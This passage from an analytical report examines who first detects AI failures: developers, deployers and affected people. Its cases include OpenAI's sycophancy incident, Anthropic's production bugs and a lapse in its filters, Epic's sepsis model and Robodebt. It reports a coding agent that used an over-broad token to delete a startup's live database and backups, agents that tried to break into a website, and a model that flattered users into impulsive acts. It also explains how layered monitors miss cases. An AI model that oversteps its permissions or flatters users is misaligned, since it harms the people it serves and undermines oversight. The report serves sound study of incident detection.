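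Other proposals concern people inside companies and investors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests an anonymous channel through which engineers could describe failures without fear of reprisal. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US securities regulator define material AI incidents, with systematic model failures and major outages as examples, which would give companies less room to decide that an incident doesn't matter.

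Wider reporting duties add to companies' work, and NHTSA has already cut back some of those it imposes. According to a 2026 NHTSA filing, companies once had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten. In 2025, NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring monthly reports when there was nothing to report, ended most duplicate reporting and set a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor automated driving crashes. NHTSA said it aimed to reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits.

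For near misses, volume may be a bigger problem than paperwork. If a hypothetical developer handled a billion messages a day and its filters flagged one in 100,000 as a possible near miss, it would have 10,000 to report every day. Sidhu and colleagues observe that people already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. A regulator with a few dozen staff could not read that many reports and could easily miss an important one. Monthly totals, with full reports only for near misses that could have been severe, would be more manageable.

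Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. NHTSA requires a crash report whether or not the company agrees with the information in it, and a plaintiff's lawyer may read the published version. GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. But too much protection could make it harder for injured people to hold a company to account.

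Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for failures. A carmaker that installs better telemetry will learn of more crashes, have more to report and look worse in the statistics. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can receive data or monitor its vehicles to identify and report incidents. That would have closed the gap at Ford, but it might also tempt other companies to collect less data. Requiring every company to meet a minimum standard for monitoring would remove that temptation.

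### Why the records rarely show who noticed first

The AI Incident Database names the developer, the deployer and the people harmed where it can, and records who published and submitted each report. It doesn't systematically record who first suspected a problem, and the first published account is a poor substitute for that information. For example, Weill Cornell Medicine learned on 6 September 2026 that patient data had gone into AI tools without authorisation, but the database dates its copy of the notice 14 November. The notice includes the date the institution found out, but doesn't identify which employee, patient or researcher reported the problem.

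First-hand accounts do reach the database. In November 2026 it also added a Japanese city's notice about a self-driving bus that had hit a stone wall, and a report by the research group Epoch AI on AI agents that had tried to break into its website. Both came from organisations that noticed a problem and chose to publish it. Comparing how often deployers and affected people appear in such records would therefore show who publishes problems, which is little evidence of who notices them.

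NHTSA's source field comes closer, but it records only how the company found out. For the San Antonio crash, an accurate entry would be a social media post, although people at the scene must have known about the crash two weeks before Ford did. They may not have known that BlueCruise was on. An AI incident form could have separate fields for who first saw the harm, who first suspected the AI system, who confirmed its role, and when each did so.

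## What developers can see

Incident records rarely show who first suspected a failure, but some developers have published postmortems, or accounts of what went wrong and how they found out. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer held most of the evidence, but customers' complaints did much to expose the fault.

### What only the developer holds

| Evidence | How a developer can use it | What it can miss |
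|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Compare the new version with the old one | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Training data and feedback | Look for examples or rewards that could have taught a bad habit | Changes that do harm only in combination |
| Model internals | Search the model's calculations for suspicious patterns | Patterns that researchers can't yet interpret |
| Transcripts from all customers | Screen live traffic and search stored logs | Conversations that nobody stored, and whatever happened afterwards |
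| Usage statistics | Watch ratings, complaints and cancellations | Failures that users like or don't notice |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new version of ChatGPT's model. OpenAI runs fixed sets of questions ("offline evaluations") and safety tests, and has in-house experts talk to the model. It then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, preferences and habits.

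Developers can use training records to find a fault before release or to help explain one afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, cites monitoring of training data and environments as part of its evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's failure may result from poisoned training data, human ratings that rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Outsiders seldom have access to the data, the ratings and the prompt together.

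Model internals are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a simple detector on them to recognise, for example, a pattern that tends to accompany false statements. Auditors have also used internals to look for hidden objectives. Outsiders need the developer's permission to do this unless the developer publishes the model's weights.

### From live filters to log searches

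Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers screen transcripts in layers. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check inputs and outputs as they pass through, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the live filters may miss.

Developers need several layers because the cases they are looking for are rare. Suppose 100 messages in a million need attention. A fast classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If a slower classifier keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, staff receive 81 real cases and 20 false ones, few enough to read. (These numbers are invented.)

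The process misses the other 19 real cases and leaves no sign that they existed. Staff could look for them in a random sample of the messages they were never shown, but they would have to read about 53,000 messages to find one.

A developer can sort conversations into groups by content to look for patterns that no classifier was built to find. Anthropic's tool for this, Anthropic Insights, describes each group and counts its conversations without revealing the conversations themselves. Three outside research groups received aggregate findings from 750,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, but most information of this kind stays inside the companies.

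Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access.

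The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them later. It ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

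Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

### Where the developer can't look

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their inputs and outputs. Live classifiers can still screen this traffic, but the developer can't search it later for a newly discovered kind of failure.

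A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no transcripts or usage figures from the people who download them, and it can't withdraw a faulty version once they have it. But anyone with the weights can test the model and examine its internals, so outsiders gain some of the evidence that only the developer would otherwise have.

Even a stored transcript rarely shows what happened after the AI answered. An agent's transcript shows a little more because it includes the immediate results of the agent's actions, such as an error message from a program it ran.

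### How often people notice before the monitors do

A company's monitors often miss faults even on its own servers. Sidhu and colleagues' finding that people reported 38.3% of AI cloud incidents comes from Microsoft's records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services.

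| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to bring an incident under control (in the study's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The "people" include Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% is not the share that outsiders noticed. The study also covers only detected incidents.

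Part of the difference may come from immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. But many of their monitors were also adapted from tools for ordinary cloud services. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A wrong answer that arrives on time doesn't count as a failed call, and users often had to report such answers themselves. Of the severe incidents the researchers examined closely, 14.5% involved bad output, either poor answers or malfunctioning content filters.

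Only 6.6% of people's reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' reports, but people's reports took longer to resolve. Engineers passed 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' reports, because an automatic alert usually identifies the faulty service and a customer can't. Monitors may have improved since the data ended in early 2024, but later postmortems describe similar gaps.

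### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained it had become obsequious. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

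Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but they included no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the model despite a few testers' unease because these results were favourable, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

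The A/B test was a particularly poor check for this fault. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating. If people like flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in the test. Testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the model had improved.

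OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who found the chatbot strangely effusive had nothing from the company to explain it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even if the A/B test results are good.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

OpenAI needed only a few days to react to a conspicuous fault in a widely released update. Anthropic took several weeks in the summer of 2025, when its faults affected a changing minority of requests. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's account, gives the sequence:

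- On 5 August, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- On 25 and 26 August, Anthropic introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model overlook the most likely next word.
- On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting much worse. Complaints rose sharply the same day.
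- On 31 August, in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
- Between 2 and 18 September, Anthropic introduced fixes.

Users had the clearest evidence, the bad answers themselves, but their reports were inconsistent. A conversation that had gone to the wrong server tended to stay there, so some customers had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's Bedrock service the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

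Anthropic knew what it had changed and when, but it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. Staff didn't immediately connect the complaints of 29 August with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Anthropic* (2025). A user who reported a bad answer therefore also gave engineers access to evidence already on Anthropic's servers. On its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate these bugs".

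Better testing might have reduced this dependence on users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. It would probably have caught the Thai and Chinese text before customers did, although such a check is much easier to think of after the fault has appeared.

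### More complaints in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published in April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. It had measured both effects correctly but misjudged which one its customers cared about more.

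Anthropic intended its change of 26 March to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken earlier steps. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

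On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no decline in quality, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It credits the solution to people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples. It now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

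Automated checks may catch more of these faults in future. When Anthropic later had its models review the code changes behind the March bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault and the older Opus 4.6 did not. That was an easier task than routine review, because Anthropic already knew which changes to examine.

### What only the developer can count

Some problems are too scattered for complaints to reveal their scale. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of mental distress. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations partly on one of these figures. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, as reported in The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

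| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The same percentages would now represent at least an eighth more people.

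The table shows the number of people in distress, many of whom would be in distress even if they didn't use ChatGPT. The relevant failure is a bad reply from ChatGPT to one of them.

OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in live traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how many of these replies remain.

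In published scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of substandard replies fell from 23% to 9% for suicide and self-harm (a 61% reduction) and from 73% to 8% for psychosis and mania (an 89% reduction). The test result for suicide is close to the estimate for live traffic, but the one for psychosis suggests a much larger improvement than users got.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. If 0.10% of users show a sign and the classifier wrongly flags another 0.05%, the estimate would be 0.15%, and a third of the users counted would be false alarms. The clinicians who graded the model's replies sometimes disagreed too, agreeing with each other in 71% to 77% of cases.

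### Who pays when a developer finds a fault

Developers have the most evidence, but they also bear much of the burden when they find a fault. They may have to delay a release, withdraw a product or compensate customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it reset usage limits for all subscribers. They may also have to correct their assurances. After discovering the gap in its bioweapon filters, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

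Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a search that has a 20% chance of finding a fault, which would cost $5 million to fix and disclose. On average, searching costs 1 + 0.2 × 5 = $2 million. If the developer doesn't search and someone else exposes the fault, the developer loses $50 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. With a 50% chance of exposure, not searching costs 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = $5 million on average, which is more than searching costs. With a 5% chance, it costs only $0.5 million.

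In this invented example, searching saves money only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The developer therefore has less financial reason to look for a fault when other people are less likely to find it, and the least reason when only the developer can find it. The calculation also omits harm to people who never trace it to the developer.

Reputation and repeat customers push the other way. Willison thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit" from the 2025 bugs. During the 2026 complaints, Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Programmers are demanding customers because they can check the product's work every day. These pressures are much weaker if users enjoy the fault, as some seem to have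 done with GPT-4o, or if the person harmed was never the developer's customer, such as a rejected loan applicant.

Liability can protect people who aren't customers. The Daily Aus reports that the family of an American high school student has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. But a lawsuit depends on attributing the harm to the AI system, and the risk of being sued can discourage a developer from looking for failures, much as a duty to report them can.

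Observers sometimes give a company credit for openness. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought moderately better of Anthropic after its August disclosures, assuming it had not left out the worst. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

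## What deployers can see

A developer's records usually stop at the system's answer, but the deployer often learns what happened next. A hospital knows whether the patient fell ill, and an insurer may find out whether a flagged claim was fraudulent. Deployers also know what they wanted the system to do and whom they serve, so they can recognise an answer that is reasonable in general but wrong for their own patients or customers.

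### When the outcome arrives

How much a deployer can learn depends on how soon it sees the outcome, and in which cases.

| When the deployer learns the outcome | Example | What limits the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours or days | A patient with a low risk score develops a serious infection | Someone has to compare scores with diagnoses |
| After months or years | A borrower defaults | The developer may have replaced the model by then |
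| Only for some cases | Approved applicants repay or default, but a lender never observes rejected applicants repaying | The lender can count bad approvals but not bad refusals |
| Never | A council's chatbot wrongly tells a resident not to bother claiming a benefit | The resident never applies, so the council sees nothing unusual |

A deployer that learns the outcomes of only some cases can mistake a poor model for a good one. Suppose an insurer's model flags 100 of 10,000 claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 60 of them. If 0.1% of the other 9,900 claims are also fraudulent, the model has caught 60 of about 70 frauds. If 1% are, it has caught only 60 of 159. The insurer sees the same 60 confirmed frauds either way, and can tell the difference only by investigating a random sample of the claims the model passed. A lender could similarly approve a few randomly chosen applicants its model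 would refuse, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

### Michigan tests its sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, including those of the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) used patient records to check the model's risk scores against what had happened to Michigan's own patients. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, for which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes.

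The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The model scored 0.63 at Michigan. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

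Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. Many of its correct alerts also added little, because doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified.

Staff would have found the misses much harder to notice than the false alarms. A false alarm interrupts somebody, but when the model misses a case, nothing appears on the screen. Michigan could count the misses because it had stored both the scores and the diagnoses, and had researchers to compare them.

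Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A deployer with outcome data must still decide which outcome matters.

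Other hospitals found similar problems. When Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites, the original model's AUC was 0.65, and individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes. By contrast, Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration nearly matched the company's figure, scoring 0.79 in outside tests compared with Epic's 0.80.

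In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four large health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. It outperformed the original model at all four.

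The new version still has serious limits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the hospital visits it flagged did not involve sepsis. It also can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, according to Epic. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, had the new one.

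### How many hospitals check

Many hospitals don't test their models as Michigan did. A national survey study led by Paige Nong, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

ONC, the US government's health information technology office, has published newer figures from the same annual survey. They cover hospitals that use predictive AI.

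| Check | At least a few models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The 61% and 44% in Nong's study are close to the figures in the middle column, so they are probably also the shares of hospitals that checked most or all of their models. Comparing them with the 82% and 74% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

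*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that about a third of hospitals using predictive models in 2024 did none of the three checks on most of those models. All these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals surveyed replied. A hospital could also answer yes after a far less thorough test than Michigan's.

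The latest update, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), covers adoption but not testing. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. If the software leaves out a symptom, no later blood test will reveal the omission, so someone who was there has to read the notes while they still remember the conversation.

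Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local tests. Nong, quoted by the University of Minnesota, explains that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while others buy off-the-shelf models that may not suit local needs.

Poorer hospitals have been partly protected because fewer of them use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. But that protection may be weakening. After allowing for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found no clear gap in the use of generative AI between critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, and other hospitals.

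### What a business can see of its own agent

A business that gives an AI agent a task can inspect the files it changed, the commands it ran and the bill. During the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD audited 6,852 session files and found a change in the tool's behaviour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

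Bills can also reveal a fault. Anthropic believes that the bug that repeatedly cleared Claude's old reasoning also made customers use up their allowances faster. Each time the reasoning was cleared, the system could no longer reuse stored work from earlier in the conversation. Customers could see that Claude was forgetting things and that their allowances were running out faster, but they had little reason to suspect a single bug.

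A customer may not be able to see the agent's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from the interface. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to Laurenzo's analysis in the discussion thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*. He said the setting affected only the display and not how much Claude reasoned. Customers could not confirm this from logs that omitted the reasoning.

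Deployers may also miss changes to the product. Fortune (2026) describes complaints that Anthropic had quietly reduced Claude's default effort. A spokesperson said the company had listed the change in its public log of updates, and Anthropic says it also explained the change in a message inside the product. Customers who read every notice still won't learn about bugs the developer hasn't found.

A customer also cannot easily tell whether others have the same fault. Anthropic's three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so two companies that compared their problems might have concluded that these were unrelated.

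Deployers hold some evidence that the developer may lack. Examples from Ezell and colleagues include the permissions and accounts a user gave the agent, and the software installed on the user's computer. They recommend that incident reports identify the exact version of the model and system. Reporting quickly also matters because Anthropic, for example, normally keeps inputs and outputs for only 30 days. If a company discovers damage two months later, it may have the only surviving log.

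Some damage is obvious to deployers without an audit. In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

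Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, could reconstruct much of how an AI coding agent had wiped his company's database. A mistake in a test environment had reached live data because the agent could use an access token with broad permissions. Railway, the cloud provider, required no confirmation before a deletion and stored the backups on the same volume as the database. Crane put more weight on these weaknesses than on the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. But he couldn't tell from PocketOS's records how often Claude made similar mistakes for other companies.

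PocketOS noticed the failure because everything disappeared at once. If the agent had instead mispriced one booking in 200, the company might have found out only when a customer complained, and undercharged customers probably wouldn't have complained.

### Staff who defer to the system

Employees can't report errors they accept as correct. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

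The researchers also tried the popular remedy of showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over giving no explanation could have been due to chance. The experiment used written cases, so clinicians treating a real patient might be more sceptical, or less sceptical because they are busier.

Deference can also distort the outcome data hospitals would use to check a model. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture, given antibiotics and found signs of organ failure. If an alert prompted staff to order the culture and antibiotics, it could therefore look correct partly because they had followed it. Patients with untreated sepsis were not counted as having it.

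Wong and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model arrived. When they scored the model's predictions only up to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an antibiotic order, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. These results are reassuring, but all four health systems had previously used alerts from the original model, so the historical rates may have had the same distortion. Running both models silently would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

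### Too few cases in one place

A small hospital may want to test its model but have too few cases to learn much on its own, like the single deployer in the earlier example of an AI update.

Hospitals can get around this by pooling results without exchanging patients' records. In the 2026 sepsis study, each of the four health systems analysed its own data in the same way and shared only the results. Together they covered 227,091 hospital visits and 7,401 cases of sepsis.

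The method worked, but a small hospital still can't rely on the average alone. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model locally, which is hardest for those with the fewest patients. Small hospitals might benefit more from pooling data with similar hospitals than from using an average from large ones.

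### Contracts and reputation

A deployer that finds a fault may not be free to disclose it. Politico's *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in U.S.-funded software* (2015) examined 11 contracts between health care organisations and makers of electronic record systems. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information about the product confidential. The makers said they meant these clauses to protect intellectual property and rarely used them.

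US rules issued in 2020 under the 21st Century Cures Act prohibit makers of certified health record software from restricting most communication about matters such as usability and security. Their effect is hard to judge because hospitals were already publishing tests of Epic's models that year. The rules don't protect a bank or an employer that wants to criticise its AI supplier.

Even without a restrictive contract, a deployer may stay silent to avoid looking careless. Most of the 22 studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed came from university medical centres. Researchers there can advance their careers by publishing a critical result, but an ordinary company has less to gain from doing so.

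Publicity worked quickly for PocketOS. Within days of Crane posting an account on X, Railway's chief executive wrote to say that the company had recovered the data. Railway also stopped allowing agents to bypass its delay on deletions, according to Tom's Hardware. But PocketOS's customers already knew about the outage, and Crane could point to weaknesses in a supplier's product. A lender that publicized its discovery that it had wrongly refused thousands of people would be telling its customers something they didn't know, and they could sue.

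## What affected people can see

People wrongly refused a loan can sue only if they find out that the refusal was wrong. Affected people know things about their own lives that no developer or deployer has on file, such as which weeks they worked, but most see only one case. How much they can learn from it depends on whether they use the system, are the subject of its decision or only live with its effects.

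### Users can check what they already know

Users see the answer itself, so they quickly notice failures that take no expertise to recognise, such as Thai characters in an English sentence or code that doesn't run. An accountant will spot an out-of-date tax threshold. But people often ask about things they don't know. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can't recognise a wrong answer by reading it. If they get worse, they may blame the illness rather than the advice.

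Users also can't see what an answer left out, or how the system would have answered the same question from somebody else. If a chatbot mentioned fewer legal options to people who wrote in poor English, each of them might still find the answer helpful. Regular users have an advantage over occasional ones because they remember how the system used to behave, which is how programmers came to suspect that something had changed in Claude Code.

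### Subjects of decisions see one result

People affected by a decision may not know that a machine made it. They first notice results that contradict facts they are sure of, like a bill for money they don't owe. They have almost no chance of noticing that a model ranked their job application fortieth instead of tenth.

People harmed by an AI system may not know anyone else with the same problem. Suppose a system wrongs one person in 1,000, and each victim has 150 friends, relatives and colleagues who are as likely as anyone to be affected. The chance that at least one of them is also a victim is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%. If only one victim in five talks about it, which is plausible when the system has accused them of fraud, the chance of hearing about another case is about 3%.

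Three public scandals show how victims overcame this isolation. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt automatically compared income records, and the British Post Office's Horizon was accounting software. None of these systems was modern AI, but all three produced results that people could not easily check or challenge.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had cheated. Government Technology reported that the system made fraud findings without any human check from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, some on cases going back to 2007. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits while underemployed in 2013, told Northern Express that a bill for almost $9,000 simply arrived in the mail. She later cleared her name.

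Michigan's Auditor General found that the state had never notified many of the people it accused of fraud, Michigan Public (2016) reported. The accused had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds.

One common error came from averaging wages. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. The agency spreads that over all 13 weeks, which gives $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in every week of her claim. She knows when she stopped work and may have the payslips to prove it, but she doesn't know that the agency averaged her pay or that it did the same to thousands of others.

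The agency was in a better position to see the pattern, because its fraud findings rose sharply after the switch to MiDAS and only 8% of those appealed were upheld. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate among appeals higher than the overall rate. But the state found a similar error rate when it reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

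Staff had been involved in about 28,000 further findings. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals, and human review does little to prevent such errors if staff apply the same faulty rule.

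### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's income from tax records over time, compared the result with what they had told the welfare agency, and sent them a debt notice if the two didn't match. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

That is about A$2,000 each, a lot for someone on benefits but far less than a court case costs. Victoria Legal Aid took on the case of one recipient, Deanna Amato. In 2019 the government conceded that it could not lawfully establish her debt from averaged tax data alone. As BTW Media points out, the concession spared the government a contested trial of the whole scheme. That November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

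By then the scheme had faced heavy public criticism for about three years, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. People other than the victims had also noticed problems. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's 93%, because in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the people with those debts may have owed something. The prime minister apologised that June, and the government later settled a class action. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* puts the settlement at A$751 million in repayments and A$112 million in interest.

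### Horizon

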